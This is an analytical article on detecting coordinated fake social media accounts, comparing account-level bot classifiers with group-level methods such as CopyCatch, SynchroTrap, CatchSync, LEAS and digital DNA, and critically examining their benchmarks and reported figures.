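# Detecting coordinated social media accounts as groups: methods, assumptions and the cost of evasion

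## Why did judging accounts one at a time stop working?

A social bot is a social media account that poses as an ordinary person but is run wholly or partly by software. The people and organisations that control bots, called operators, use them to inflate public figures' follower counts, spread links and advertising, and make political causes look more popular than they are. *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* (Cresci, 2020) reported that fake followers cost as little as $12 per thousand.

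Researchers and platforms disagree about how many bots there are. Varol, Ferrara and colleagues (2017), in *Online Human-Bot Interactions*, estimated that between 9% and 15% of active Twitter accounts were bots, while Twitter claimed that bots made up less than 5% of the users it could earn money from. The count also depends on the definition. Many computer scientists count any account with some automation as a bot, and many accounts are hybrids, in which a person occasionally writes a reply.

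Account-level bot detection scores each account separately, from its own profile, posts and connections. Group-level detection looks for suspicious similarity or synchrony across many accounts. The field began around 2010 with account-level methods, and from about 2013 several research teams independently turned to group-level ones. By then operators had learned to build bots that looked human individually, but the bots still had to work together to have much effect.

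### Measuring a detector

If a detector checks 100 bots and 100 real people, and flags 40 of the bots and 10 of the people, its precision, the share of flagged accounts that are bots, is 40/50, or 0.80. Its recall, the share of bots it flagged, is 40/100, or 0.40. Its specificity, the share of real people it did not flag, is 90/100, or 0.90.

A detector can get perfect recall by flagging every account, or perfect precision by flagging only one obvious bot. Researchers therefore often also report the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which uses all four possible outcomes: bots flagged (true positives, TP), people left alone (true negatives, TN), people flagged (false positives, FP) and bots missed (false negatives, FN).

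MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The value ranges from −1 when every label is wrong to 1 when every label is right, and random flagging scores about 0. In the example it is (40 × 90 − 10 × 60) / √(50 × 100 × 100 × 150), or about 0.35. That is a poor result, although the detector's precision of 0.80 sounds respectable.

### How early detectors scored an account

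Most early detectors used supervised machine learning. Researchers labelled accounts as bot or human, described each one by a list of numbers, and trained a standard algorithm to predict the label from those numbers.

BotOrNot, a public service that Indiana University released in May 2014 and later renamed Botometer, is the best-known example. A user enters a Twitter name, and the service fetches the account's recent tweets and recent tweets that mention it. It then computes more than 1,000 features in six classes: the account's profile data, its contacts, the networks formed by its retweets and mentions, the timing of its posts, their language, and their emotional tone (Davis, Varol and colleagues, 2016, *BotOrNot*). A random forest, an algorithm that combines the outputs of many decision trees, turns these features into a score for how bot-like the account is.

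Davis and colleagues trained BotOrNot on about 15,000 bots and 16,000 human accounts. The bots came from an earlier project at Texas A&M University, where researchers had set up decoy accounts from December 2009 and collected the spammers they attracted. BotOrNot reached an AUC of 0.95, meaning that a randomly chosen bot had a 95% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen human. Davis and colleagues warned that this probably overstated its performance by 2016, because the training data were old.

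A supervised detector finds bots that resemble its training examples, so an operator can evade it by making bots that don't. Cresci's review describes three waves of bots. Until around 2011, most were crude, with few connections and obvious signs of automation. *Empirical Evaluation and New Design for Fighting Evolving Twitter Spammers* (Yang, Harkreader and Gu, 2013) studied a second wave, which had many more connections and no longer repeated the same message. The paper's classifier caught these bots at first but later failed on a third wave, whose profiles and posts looked much like those of real users.

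Varol and colleagues measured the decline on BotOrNot's model. They drew 3,000 accounts from about 14 million active ones, spread evenly over the range of bot scores, and labelled each by reading its public profile, with the help of four volunteers. The old model's AUC on these accounts was 0.85, down from 0.95 on the kind of data it was trained on. When they added the new labels to the training data, the AUC rose to 0.94. The newer bots still looked more human than the older ones. A model trained on a mixture of old and new accounts most often scored the newer bots around 0.6 and the older bots around 0.9.

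So retraining on fresh data recovered most of the lost performance, at least as measured, but the labels behind that measurement are weak. The annotators looked at one profile at a time, and any two of them agreed on only 75% of accounts on average. A bot that fooled them was labeled human, and the retrained model was then scored as correct for classifying it as human.

Retraining also helps only with kinds of bots that somebody has already found. Sayyadiharikandeh, Varol and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Novel Social Bots by Ensembles of Specialized Classifiers*, report that recall drops drastically on kinds of bots absent from the training data. They trained a separate classifier for each known kind and combined the outputs. This method raised recall on unfamiliar bots and was used in the fourth version of Botometer. Account-level detection was therefore still improving well after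 researchers had begun to call it obsolete.

### The 2017 experiments

The main evidence for that claim comes from *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots* (2017), for which Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues collected three sets of social spambots, their term for spam accounts that closely imitate ordinary users.

One of the three sets came from the 2014 election for mayor of Rome, where a runner-up hired a marketing firm that ran almost 1,000 automated accounts. Every profile had a stolen photograph, an invented biography and a location. The accounts had thousands of followers, most of them real people, and posted a few tweets a day, mainly quotations, songs and YouTube videos. Dozens of real users tried to start conversations with them. But whenever the candidate tweeted, all of the accounts retweeted him within a few minutes. The other two sets were 3,457 accounts promoting Talnts, a mobile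 app for hiring artists, and 464 accounts advertising products on Amazon. The researchers compared these with older, simpler spambots, fake followers bought from online vendors, and 3,474 genuine accounts.

The researchers let the accounts run for years, then used Twitter's interface to check which ones still existed. The survival rate was 96.5% for genuine accounts and almost the same for social spambots: 95.2% for the Rome set, 96.1% for Talnts and 99.6% for Amazon. Only 25.4% of the fake followers and one of 100 bots that spread scam links were left.

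Cresci and colleagues took this as a sign that Twitter could not recognise the new bots. The contrast is real, but a bot's age does not fully explain it. The spammers in the training set of Yang and colleagues had accounts dating on average from 2009, yet 88.9% were still on Twitter. The scam-link bots that Twitter wiped out were younger than most of the social spambots. Evidently, crude and elaborate bots existed at the same time, and a bot's design affected its survival more than its age did.

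In the second experiment, 247 people from 42 countries classified 4,428 accounts through the crowdsourcing site CrowdFlower, for ten US cents per five accounts. At least three people judged each account, and the majority decided its label. They correctly labelled 91% of the traditional spambots and 92% of the genuine accounts, but recognised only 24% of the social spambots (328 of 1,393) and took the other 1,065 for real people.

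The way the researchers chose contributors may account for some of that gap. They kept only people who answered more than 70% of a set of test questions correctly. Those questions included traditional spambots and genuine accounts, so everyone in the study had already shown some skill at identifying both, which may have inflated the 91%. But the selection cannot explain why the same people did far worse than chance on the social spambots.

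The third experiment compared detection methods on two test sets, each described as half genuine accounts and half bots. Test set 1 used the Rome bots and test set 2 the Amazon bots. The Talnts accounts, by far the largest of the three groups, appear in neither.

| Method | What it examines | Recall, Rome | MCC, Rome | Recall, Amazon | MCC, Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter's own countermeasures | not public | 0.094 | 0.252 | 0.004 | 0.046 |
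| Crowd contributors | one account at a time | 0.080 | 0.001 | 0.509 | 0.470 |
| BotOrNot | one account at a time | 0.208 | 0.174 | 0.950 | 0.738 |
| Classifier of Yang and colleagues | one account at a time | 0.170 | 0.043 | 0.409 | 0.287 |
| Clustering method of Miller and colleagues | many accounts, mostly by their text | 0.358 | 0.059 | 0.306 | −0.043 |
| Graph method of Ahmed and Abulaish, modified | many accounts, by links, hashtags, mentions and retweets | 0.944 | 0.886 | 0.935 | 0.847 |
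| Digital DNA | many accounts, by their sequences of actions | 0.972 | 0.952 | 0.858 | 0.867 |

BotOrNot found about one in five of the Rome bots, and the classifier that Yang and colleagues designed for evolving spammers found fewer. The two successful methods both compare accounts with one another. Ahmed and Abulaish's method describes each account by statistics on its links, hashtags, mentions and retweets, measures the distance between every pair of accounts, and searches the resulting graph for clusters. Digital DNA writes each account's actions as a string of letters and searches for long sequences that many accounts share.

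Comparing accounts did not always work, however. The clustering method of Miller and colleagues also groups accounts by similarity, and it was close to useless on both sets. Of its 126 features, 95 concern the text of tweets, and the bots were posting the same sort of quotations and retweets as everyone else. A group method therefore has to compare something that the operator has not already disguised.

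BotOrNot, a free public tool, caught 95% of the Amazon bots, and even the crowd recognised half, but Twitter had not suspended any of them. Their survival on the platform is therefore weak evidence that they were hard to detect. Twitter may have had other reasons for leaving them up.

BotOrNot's MCC of 0.738 on this set also looks too low. Accuracy, the share of all accounts labelled correctly, is a weighted average of recall and specificity, so it must lie between them. But BotOrNot's published accuracy of 0.922 is below both its recall of 0.950 and its specificity of 0.981. A specificity of 0.918, the value given for the Rome set, would make the figures consistent, but only if about 13% of the accounts BotOrNot scored were bots. With that specificity and the same recall, an even mix of bots and humans would give an MCC of about 0.87, level with digital DNA and slightly above the graph method.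 The Rome figures imply about 26% bots, and an even mix would only raise the MCC there from 0.17 to 0.18. The evidence against account-level detection in this benchmark therefore comes from the Rome bots.

### What tilts the benchmark

Cresci and colleagues invented Digital DNA and tested it on data they had collected themselves. They also modified the other high-scoring method, by Ahmed and Abulaish, which originally put every account, bot or human, into one cluster on both test sets. After searching for better settings without success, they replaced its clustering algorithm, and only the altered version scored highly. They made no similar changes to BotOrNot, which they queried as it was, or to Yang and colleagues' classifier, which they trained on its original data.

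The labels are a more serious worry. To decide which accounts were social spambots, the researchers compared every suspect with all the others and looked for shared behaviour, because their crowd test had shown that people judge single profiles badly. An account therefore counted as a bot largely because it resembled other accounts, which is also what a group detector looks for, so the high recall of group methods is partly a result of the labelling. Only 50.05% of the Rome candidate's retweeters received the bot label. If some of the rest were bots that behaved differently from the labelled ones, the benchmark either left them out or could not have counted them as misses.

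Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, found that checking whether an account has ever tweeted the word "earthquake" separates bots from humans in the full 2017 collection with an accuracy of 0.98. The human accounts came from an earlier project on natural disasters, in which an automated account replied to people who mentioned earthquakes and asked them for details. Hays and colleagues found similar shortcuts in most of the 11 public bot datasets they examined. In most cases, a detector trained on one dataset did little better than guessing on another.

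Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2023) replied in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* that the earthquake rule uses information nobody has when hunting for unknown bots. They added that bots come in botnets, groups that a single operator creates and runs for a common purpose, so every sample of bots will have quirks, and no one can draw a representative sample of undiscovered botnets. Both points are sound, but the humans in the benchmark are still a narrow group of Twitter users who had tweeted about earthquakes and were willing to answer a stranger. Neither of the winning group methods looks for particular words, so the shortcut does not explain their scores. However, the benchmark doesn't test how they would treat fans, activists or other real people who act alike. Its even mix of bots and humans also makes precision look higher than it would be in most real settings,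 where bots are a much smaller share of accounts.

Judging accounts one at a time also led to real people being labelled as bots. On the figures above, BotOrNot flagged about 8% of the genuine accounts. In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) accuse social scientists of treating every account above an arbitrary score as a bot, and so of studying misclassified people. They doubt that anyone has presented a credible example of a malicious social bot, and they advise readers to ignore any claim about bots that comes without a list of accounts. This last objection applies less to the Rome accounts, because the 2017 data are public, than to the many studies that relied on scores alone.

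### The argument for looking at groups

Cresci and colleagues argued from the Rome case that, however sophisticated a single bot may be, "a large enough group of spambots will still leave traces of automation" because its members have a common goal. One account achieves little, so an operator needs many, and they must all push the same candidate, product or hashtag. That shared activity remains visible however carefully the operator disguises each profile. Real people, on this view, vary much more in what they do and when. To hide the group, an operator has to use fewer accounts, spread out their actions or make them behave differently from one another, and each of these reduces the group's effect.

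Cresci and colleagues concluded that group-level analysis "might" make evasion significantly harder. Their caution was justified, because their experiments did not test this. The accounts in their test sets dated on average from 2011 and 2012, before most group detectors existed, so the operators had no reason to hide from one. High scores on such bots are evidence that group methods could catch operators who were not trying to avoid them, but they don't show how much evasion would cost an operator who was trying.

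Group detectors pick up coordination, whether people or software run the accounts. A hundred paid humans who retweet a politician on command would look much like a hundred bots doing the same. Some methods do not identify individual accounts. One, developed by Viswanath and colleagues and tested by Cresci and colleagues, compares the join dates and follower counts of a whole crowd with those of a normal crowd. It can indicate that somebody has tampered with the crowd, but another tool is needed to find the accounts responsible.

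Researchers took up group detection quickly. CopyCatch, a system for spotting accounts that act on the same targets at about the same times, dates from 2013, and other group methods followed every year or two. For his 2020 review, Cresci sorted 236 bot detectors published since 2010 by hand and found that 2018 was the first year in which new group methods outnumbered new account-level ones. Facebook and Twitter both acknowledged the importance of coordinated, inauthentic behaviour that same year. The count shows which methods researchers chose to build, but not how well they worked. Researchers also kept building new supervised detectors, even though these were known to have trouble with unfamiliar bots.

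Among the detectors Cresci sorted, all those that relied on the text of posts were supervised and judged accounts one at a time. Hardly anyone had tried to find groups by comparing what their members wrote. He concluded that researchers should measure suspicious coordination, whether people or software run the accounts, instead of asking whether each account is a bot. He also wrote that no one had yet proposed a computational way to tell inauthentic coordination from authentic coordination.

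## How are accounts caught acting on the same targets together?

An operator who sells popularity uses the same accounts for one customer after another, so the accounts act on the same targets at about the same times. Researchers call this lockstep behaviour. They can detect it without reading posts or judging profiles, using a record of which accounts acted on which targets and, for most methods, when.

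Facebook had such a record for likes. Organisations run Pages there, and users "like" a Page to follow it. A high like count makes a Page look popular and helps its posts reach more people. Each user can like a Page only once, so a seller of likes needs many accounts. These are hard to get, because Facebook looks for fake accounts and tries to stop the theft of real ones. In *CopyCatch*, Beutel, Xu and colleagues (2013) reasoned that sellers would therefore have to reuse the accounts they had, and built a detector for that reuse.

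### The rule in CopyCatch

CopyCatch works on a graph with users on one side and Pages on the other. A line joins a user to a Page for every like and carries the time of that like. A group is suspicious if at least n users have all liked the same m Pages, and if for each Page all of those likes fall within a short time window:

|t(i, j) − c(j)| ≤ Δt for every user i in the group and every Page j in the set

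Here t(i, j) is the time when user i liked Page j, and c(j) is the centre of that Page's window, which is 2Δt wide.

The time window is centred separately for each Page, so a group that liked one Page together in January and another in July still matches on both. If a single window covered the whole group, an operator could wait for it to pass and start again. Separate windows also limit how fast a group can deliver likes without meeting the rule.

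Beutel and colleagues illustrate the rule with 20 users, five Pages and a one-week window, but Facebook keeps its real settings secret. Twenty people will often like the same Page in the same week, since any popular film's Page attracts thousands of likes. The same 20 people are much less likely to coincide again on four other Pages.

In real groups, some accounts skip some targets. CopyCatch allows for this with a near-match parameter, ρ, between 0 and 1. A user belongs to the group if they liked at least ρ × m of the m Pages inside the time windows. With five Pages and ρ at 0.8, four likes are enough, and different users can miss different Pages. A lower ρ catches looser groups but also makes unconnected people more likely to match by chance.

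### How the search works

Finding such groups exactly is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly on large graphs. CopyCatch instead searches outward from many starting points.

The program starts each search from one randomly chosen like, such as a like of Page A on Monday at noon. It collects users who liked Page A at about that time. There may be thousands, most of them innocent, so in the early rounds it keeps only a small random sample. It then checks which other Pages these users liked at similar times, and adds Pages until it has m. Users who just happened to like Page A on Monday have little else in common, so the program drops them. If the sample includes a seller's accounts, the Pages of the seller's other customers rank highest among those the sample shares.

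The program then repeats these steps for a fixed number of rounds. It moves the centre of each Page's window to the average time at which the current users liked that Page. It also chooses the m Pages again, preferring those that the most users liked and breaking ties in favour of Pages whose likes are closest together in time. It then finds the users who match the new windows and Pages.

Beutel and colleagues proved that a slower, single-machine version always settles on an answer, because no step can reduce the number of matching likes. There is no such proof for the version that Facebook runs across many machines, but it settled within a few rounds in a test on Facebook data.

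The researchers started the search from random likes rather than from accounts Facebook already suspected. Starting from known suspects would have brought in assumptions about what attackers look like, and attackers could have exploited those assumptions to hide.

### Testing CopyCatch

The system could handle data at Facebook's scale. The researchers ran it on samples ranging from 760 million to 10.4 billion likes, using a cluster of more than 1,000 machines. The running time only about doubled as the data grew more than tenfold.

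Accuracy was harder to test because nobody had a list of the fake likes. The researchers ran the program 20 times on 3.3 billion likes, with 1,000 new random starting points each time. After the eleventh run, on average only 13% of the users it caught were new, so they concluded that it had found most of the attacks in the data.

That conclusion holds better for large attacks than for small ones. In their other test, the researchers planted 20 attacks in an artificial graph of 410 million likes and ran the program once, starting from 5,000 random likes. A group had to have at least 50 users and 25 Pages to count. The program caught nearly all of the attackers when the attacks were much larger than this, up to 1,000 users and 500 Pages, but attacks exactly at the minimum size were hard to spot.

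The random start probably explains much of the difference. An attack by 50 users on 25 Pages adds about 1,250 likes, so 5,000 likes picked at random from 410 million have only a 1.5% chance of including any from the attack. For the largest attacks, the chance is above 99%. Beutel and colleagues suggest that a few more runs would catch the attacks that one run misses. But for the smallest attacks, 20 runs would have only about a one-in-four chance of picking any of the attack's likes.

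None of the users caught in the artificial graph were innocent, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the simulated users include no fan clubs or campaigns whose members really do like the same things together.

The evidence from live use is a review of 22 clusters chosen at random from those CopyCatch caught in February 2013. Facebook's investigators found deceit behind all 22. The sample is small, so even if one in eight of the clusters CopyCatch caught were innocent, a random sample of 22 would include no innocent ones about one time in 20.

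Only five of the 22 clusters came from fake accounts. Thirteen came from malicious browser extensions, which make a real person's browser like Pages without their knowledge. Two came from stolen passwords, one from malware in the operating system, and one from social engineering, in which attackers trick people into helping them. The accounts in these 17 clusters probably belonged to real people, so a detector that checks whether each profile looks human would have been unlikely to flag them.

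It also means that some of the users penalised were victims. Facebook removed some of the past month's likes from users in these clusters and stopped them from liking Pages for the next month. The number of users caught fell over about three months of use. Beutel and colleagues credit the system, together with Facebook's other defences, but the number could also have fallen because some attackers learned to avoid detection.

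### SynchroTrap: actions that repeat

CopyCatch assumes that a user can perform an action only once, which is true of likes but not of logging in or uploading photos. When actions repeat, its computation grows exponentially. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) presents SynchroTrap, a system designed to handle both one-time and repeatable actions.

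Cao and colleagues started from attacks that Facebook and Instagram had already caught. In one, 450 accounts spent a week uploading photos that advertised diet pills, switching repeatedly among a small set of IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection. In another, about 7,000 Instagram accounts followed the same users in batches, with pauses between them. Ordinary accounts showed neither pattern. Cao and colleagues attributed the difference to attackers' economic constraints, since attackers have a limited number of machines and their customers want a certain number of likes or followers by a certain date.

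SynchroTrap therefore records each action as a user, a time and an object that the attacker cannot easily vary, either an IP address or a target such as a Page. Two actions by different users match if they involve the same object and lie within a set time of each other, for instance one hour. The similarity of two users is the number of matches divided by the number of distinct actions, a measure known as Jaccard similarity:

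similarity = matches / (actions of A + actions of B − matches)

If account A logs in ten times from an address in a week, account B logs in eight times from the same address, and six of the logins match, the similarity is 6 / (10 + 8 − 6), or 0.5. For actions that a user can take only once per target, such as liking a Page, the similarity for a single target can only be 0 or 1, so SynchroTrap adds up matches and actions over all targets.

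The program then links every pair of users whose similarity exceeds a threshold and treats each connected set of users as a cluster. This is fast, but if A resembles B and B resembles C, all three end up together even if A and C have nothing in common. As a safeguard, Facebook discarded clusters of fewer than 200 accounts, because its security team had found that almost all the accounts in clusters above that size were malicious. It also cancelled only those actions that matched at least one action of every other account in the cluster, so that the owner of a hijacked account would keep their own likes and photos.

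Facebook has too many users to compare every pair, so SynchroTrap compares only users who acted on the same object. It does this one day at a time and adds the daily counts into a weekly total.

The researchers studied the results for August 2013 in detail:

| Activity | What the accounts shared | Campaigns | Accounts caught | Confirmed malicious in samples | Also caught by other Facebook systems |
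|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liking Pages | Page | 201 | 730,000 | 99.0% | 175,000 |
| Following on Instagram | followed account | 531 | 589,000 | 99.7% | 66,000 |
| Installing apps | app | 74 | 164,000 | 100% | no other system |
| Uploading photos | IP address | 29 | 120,000 | 100% | no other system |
| Logging in | IP address | 321 | 564,000 | 100% | 12,000 |

The detector found 1,156 campaigns and more than two million accounts in a month. For the three activities where Facebook already had other detectors, those detectors had missed 87% of the accounts. Many of them looked for abrupt changes in activity, so they missed accounts that acted together at a moderate pace.

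The precision figures come from Facebook's security team, which inspected random samples of the accounts. The figures are high partly by design, since Facebook chose strict settings and discarded small clusters. SynchroTrap's recall is unknown because nobody knows how many malicious accounts it missed.

As with CopyCatch, many of the accounts had real owners. Among the reviewed accounts that installed rogue apps, 28.6% were fake, 42.9% were compromised by malware, 21.4% were compromised through social engineering, and 7.1% fell into other categories. All four percentages are multiples of 1/14, which suggests a small sample.

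Many of the accounts also had well-established friendships. Cao and colleagues ran SybilRank, which ranks accounts by their connections to legitimate users, on Facebook's friendship graph. It put about 40% of the accounts caught at login at the very bottom of the ranking, but only about 15% of those caught in the other activities. Some of the photo spammers ranked high, presumably because attackers value accounts that can send photos to many friends.

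Over the first 11 weeks, the number of accounts SynchroTrap caught for liking Pages and for following on Instagram dropped after a month and then levelled off. The researchers suspect that attackers either ran short of accounts or paused to protect the ones they had. Depending on the activity, SynchroTrap caught between 5% and 15% of the accounts a second time, after somebody had solved the challenge Facebook sent them, such as a puzzle meant to stop software.

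### CatchSync: no timestamps

A platform has a record of when each action happened, but an outsider often has only a snapshot of who follows whom. In *CatchSync* (2014), Jiang, Cui and colleagues looked for fake followers in two such snapshots. The first, of Twitter in July 2009, had 42 million accounts and 1.5 billion follow links. The second, of the Chinese network Tencent Weibo in January 2011, had 117 million accounts and 3.1 billion links.

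CatchSync checks whether the accounts that one user follows are unusually similar to each other, rather than whether two users follow the same accounts. It describes each followed account by its number of followers and its authoritativeness, a score that is higher when those followers also follow other prominent accounts. Jiang, Cui and colleagues explain in *Catching Synchronized Behaviors in Large Networks* (2016), a longer version of the CatchSync paper, why accounts that buy followers stand out on these measures. These accounts have more followers than ordinary users but fewer than celebrities, and their authoritativeness is low for their size because most of their followers are bots that follow nobody important.

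The method lays a grid over a chart of these two numbers and gives each follower two scores:

- Synchronicity is the share of all pairs of the account's targets that fall in the same grid cell.
- Normality is the share of pairs that fall in the same cell when one member is a target of the account and the other is any account on the network.

An account's synchronicity is 1 if all 20 of its targets fall in one cell, and 0.1 if they are spread evenly over ten cells. If all the targets fall in one cell that holds only a thousandth of the accounts on the network, the account's normality is 0.001. An account with high synchronicity and low normality follows people who are very like each other and unlike most other users.

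High synchronicity alone would be a poor test, because most accounts on a network are small and sit in a few crowded cells. Someone who follows 20 ordinary friends will have similar targets too. Jiang and colleagues therefore worked out the lowest synchronicity that is possible at each level of normality:

s_min = (−M n² + 2n − s_b) / (1 − M s_b)

M is the number of cells, n is the account's normality, and s_b is the chance that two accounts drawn from the whole network share a cell. CatchSync measures how far each account lies above this floor and flags those more than three standard deviations above the average distance. It then flags targets with an unusually large share of flagged followers.

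The researchers tested CatchSync on artificial graphs, planting 31,000 fake followers among one to three million accounts. Its accuracy was between 0.956 and 0.998, higher than that of three rival methods. When half of the fake followers' follows went to popular accounts as camouflage, its accuracy fell to 0.792, compared with 0.433 for the best rival. These figures are useful for comparing the methods but not for judging how well they detect fake followers. Only about 1% of the accounts in the largest graph were planted, so if the figures cover the whole graph, a detector that flagged nobody would have scored about 0.99.

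The results on real accounts are weaker. Five student volunteers read the profiles and posts of 1,000 accounts from each network, half of them flagged by CatchSync. They judged 173 of the Twitter accounts and 237 of the Weibo accounts suspicious. CatchSync's reported accuracy was 0.751 on Twitter and 0.694 on Weibo, lower than the 0.827 and 0.763 that flagging no accounts would have given.

The Twitter accuracy also doesn't fit the description of the sample. If CatchSync flagged 500 of the 1,000 accounts and only 173 were suspicious, at least 327 flags were wrong and accuracy could be at most 0.673. Whatever the explanation, the volunteers agreed with at most 35% of the flags on Twitter and 47% on Weibo. Some of the disagreement may be the volunteers' error, because they looked at accounts one at a time, as did the crowd that missed most social spambots in the 2017 experiments.

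On a social network, the number of accounts usually falls smoothly as the number of people they follow rises. Jiang and colleagues found a spike at exactly 20 in their Twitter data, which they attribute to three million suspicious accounts that each followed 20 users from the same group. Some of these accounts had names such as Buy_AB22 and Buy_BT27. The spike disappeared when they removed the accounts CatchSync had flagged. Since CatchSync never uses this curve, they take the result as a sign that it had found most of the fake followers.

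The spike has an innocent explanation, however. The team at the Korean university KAIST that collected the Twitter data had also noticed it, and traced it to Twitter's sign-up process, which offered newcomers 20 accounts to follow with a single click. Many genuine newcomers who accepted would have followed similar accounts from the same pool. Without timestamps or other information, CatchSync cannot separate these users from bots that follow a seller's customers, and removing either group would leave the same smooth curve.

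### LEAS: starting from known spammers

Many fake YouTube comments consist of a word or two, such as "cool" or "oh", so their text offers few clues that they are fake. *In a World That Counts* (Li, Martinez and colleagues, 2015) describes Google's LEAS (Local Expansion at Scale), a system that starts from accounts YouTube's other defences have identified as spammers and looks for their accomplices.

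Every day LEAS builds a graph from the past 30 days of comments. It links two accounts if they commented on the same video, and the link is stronger the more videos they both commented on. For each known spammer, called a seed, it extracts the surrounding part of the graph. It leaves out accounts linked to more than 500 others, because known spammers rarely had that many links. The researchers connect this to the market, where sellers offered comments in packages of 15 to several hundred.

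LEAS then simulates short random walks along the links from the seed. In a tightly connected group, the walks mostly stay inside the group, so accounts close to the seed receive high scores. The program ranks the accounts by score and cuts the list where the group above the cut has the smallest share of its links leading outside. The accounts in that group are the suspected accomplices.

In a run on 3 August 2015, LEAS found about 24,000 accounts from 955 seeds, including about 8,500 that it found from more than one seed. Reviewers at Google examined a random 36 of these 8,500 and judged all of them fake. One account, found from 64 seeds, was less than ten days old and had made more than 253 posts.

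The other 15,500 accounts were found from a single seed and were harder to judge. The reviewers examined 100 of them and judged 98 fake, which is the basis for the 98% accuracy that Google reports. All 100 came from dense clusters, in which more than 70% of all possible pairs of accounts were linked, so the figure doesn't cover accounts in looser clusters. Li and colleagues suspected that some of the looser clusters were incentivised campaigns, in which users are rewarded for commenting.

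They also report that LEAS runs ten times faster than CopyCatch. They compared their own running times with those Facebook published in 2013, which came from different machines and a different graph, so the result is weak evidence of which algorithm is faster.

Unlike the other system, LEAS concentrates its search near known spammers, so it can find small groups that a random start would probably miss. But it can't find a group unless another defence has already caught a member or a close neighbour.

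### What data each method needs

| Method | Record of actions | Time information | Where the search starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CopyCatch | who liked which Page | time of every like | random likes |
| SynchroTrap | any repeated or one-time action, with its target or IP address | time of every action | all users who share a target or address |
| CatchSync | who follows whom | none | all accounts |
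| LEAS | who commented on which video | comments from the past 30 days | known spam accounts |

Who can use each method depends largely on the data it needs. Only a platform has its users' IP addresses, so outsiders can't run SynchroTrap on logins. CatchSync needs only a copy of the follow graph. Outsiders can run CopyCatch on sites that publish the time of every action.

Programmers share code on GitHub in projects called repositories. Users can give these stars, which work much like likes, and merchants sell stars in batches. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) applied its own version of Facebook's CopyCatch to 326 million stars given between July 2019 and December 2024. Unlike Facebook, the paper published its settings. The search looked for groups of at least 50 accounts and ten repositories, with at least 25 of the accounts starring each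 repository within 30 days. The paper's tool, StarScout, combined this search with a simpler rule for throwaway accounts that star one repository and then go silent. The CopyCatch search found 4.9 million of the roughly six million suspected stars.

To estimate recall, He and colleagues tested StarScout on a known malware campaign with 847 heavily starred repositories. It found 81% of the repositories and 76% of the 15,672 accounts behind them. They could check precision only indirectly, by seeing whether GitHub had since deleted what the tool flagged. Excluding repositories where fake stars were only a small share of the total, GitHub had deleted 91% of those flagged by the lockstep rule, compared with 5% of a random sample. For accounts, the figures were 49% and 3.5%. The tool may be less accurate for accounts, or GitHub may put more effort into removing malicious repositories. The researchers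 say their evidence alone would not justify punishing anyone, and that a platform should also check private information such as IP addresses.

For *Measuring, Characterizing, and Detecting Facebook Like Farms* (2017), Ikram, Onwuzurike and colleagues set up empty Pages in March 2014 and bought likes for them from several sellers. They wanted to know whether methods like CopyCatch and SynchroTrap would catch the accounts, but as researchers outside Facebook they had no precise times for the accounts' other likes. Instead, they used a method that sorts users into two groups based only on which Pages they liked. Its precision was between 86% and 98% for most of the sellers.

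For the most expensive seller, BoostLikes, precision was 47%, because the method put 588 of the 606 ordinary users into the same group as all 523 BoostLikes accounts. The BoostLikes accounts also liked popular Pages, as ordinary users do. Ikram and colleagues conclude that Facebook's own tools fail against such sellers, but their experiment can't show that because it left out timing, which both tools depend on.

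Timing might not have helped much, however. The other sellers delivered their likes in bursts, mostly within two hours, while BoostLikes spread its likes evenly over 15 days. Facebook had the exact times, and a month after the campaigns it had closed only one of the 621 BoostLikes accounts. But closures may be a poor measure of what Facebook detected. It had closed only 73 accounts from the other sellers, who had delivered more than 3,800 likes, and users caught by CopyCatch lost likes rather than their accounts.

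## How are accounts compared by the order and timing of their posts?

Lockstep methods work when accounts act on the same thing, such as a Page, a video or an IP address. Several detectors instead look for similar order or timing in accounts' actions, which can occur even when the accounts share no target. If one program runs a hundred accounts, they may post, reply and repost in similar sequences, or at nearly the same moments, whatever the posts are about.

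### The order of actions

Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues proposed digital DNA in *DNA-inspired online behavioral modeling and its application to spambot detection* (2016). The method writes an account's history as a string with one letter per action, ignoring the action's time and target. In *Social Fingerprinting* (2017), a longer paper by the same team, A is a post, C is a reply and T is a repost. A Twitter history yields at most 3,200 letters. Digital DNA had the best overall scores in the 2017 benchmark.

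The method measures how alike a group is by its longest common substring, the longest unbroken run of letters that appears in every member's string. Take four accounts:

- ATTACTTA
- CTTACTTC
- TTTACTTT
- ACCATCAC

The top three accounts share the six-letter string TTACTT. Adding the bottom account cuts the longest string they all share to two letters, AC.

The program doesn't know in advance which accounts belong together. For every group size k, from two up to the total number of accounts, it finds the longest substring that at least k accounts share. Here the length L(k) is 6 for two accounts, 6 for three and 2 for four. It can never rise as k grows, because a substring that four accounts share is also common to any three of them. A flat stretch followed by a sudden fall therefore marks the edge of a group of similar accounts. The program looks for the steepest fall:

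change at k = L(k) − L(k − 1)

At k = 4 the change is 2 − 6 = −4, so the program labels the three similar accounts as bots and the fourth as genuine. On real data, the program first smooths the curve to remove small fluctuations.

Among the bots from the Rome election, 400 accounts shared the same unbroken sequence of 774 actions. Among genuine accounts, the shared sequence became much shorter once the group grew beyond a few accounts. In the two benchmark test sets, the program wrongly flagged 18 of the 942 people mixed with the Rome bots and none of those mixed with the Amazon bots.

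The Amazon result depends on less reliable labels. Two annotators decided which accounts were bots, and a third settled their disagreements. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.82 for the Rome accounts but only 0.35 for the Amazon accounts.

The choice of letters also matters. Cresci and colleagues tried alphabets that record whether a tweet contains links, hashtags, mentions or pictures, and the MCC on the Rome mix fell only from 0.952 to about 0.91. They published no MCC for these alphabets on the Amazon mix. In their 2016 paper, however, they had found that content strings barely distinguished the Amazon bots from genuine users, while strings of posts, replies and reposts distinguished them almost perfectly.

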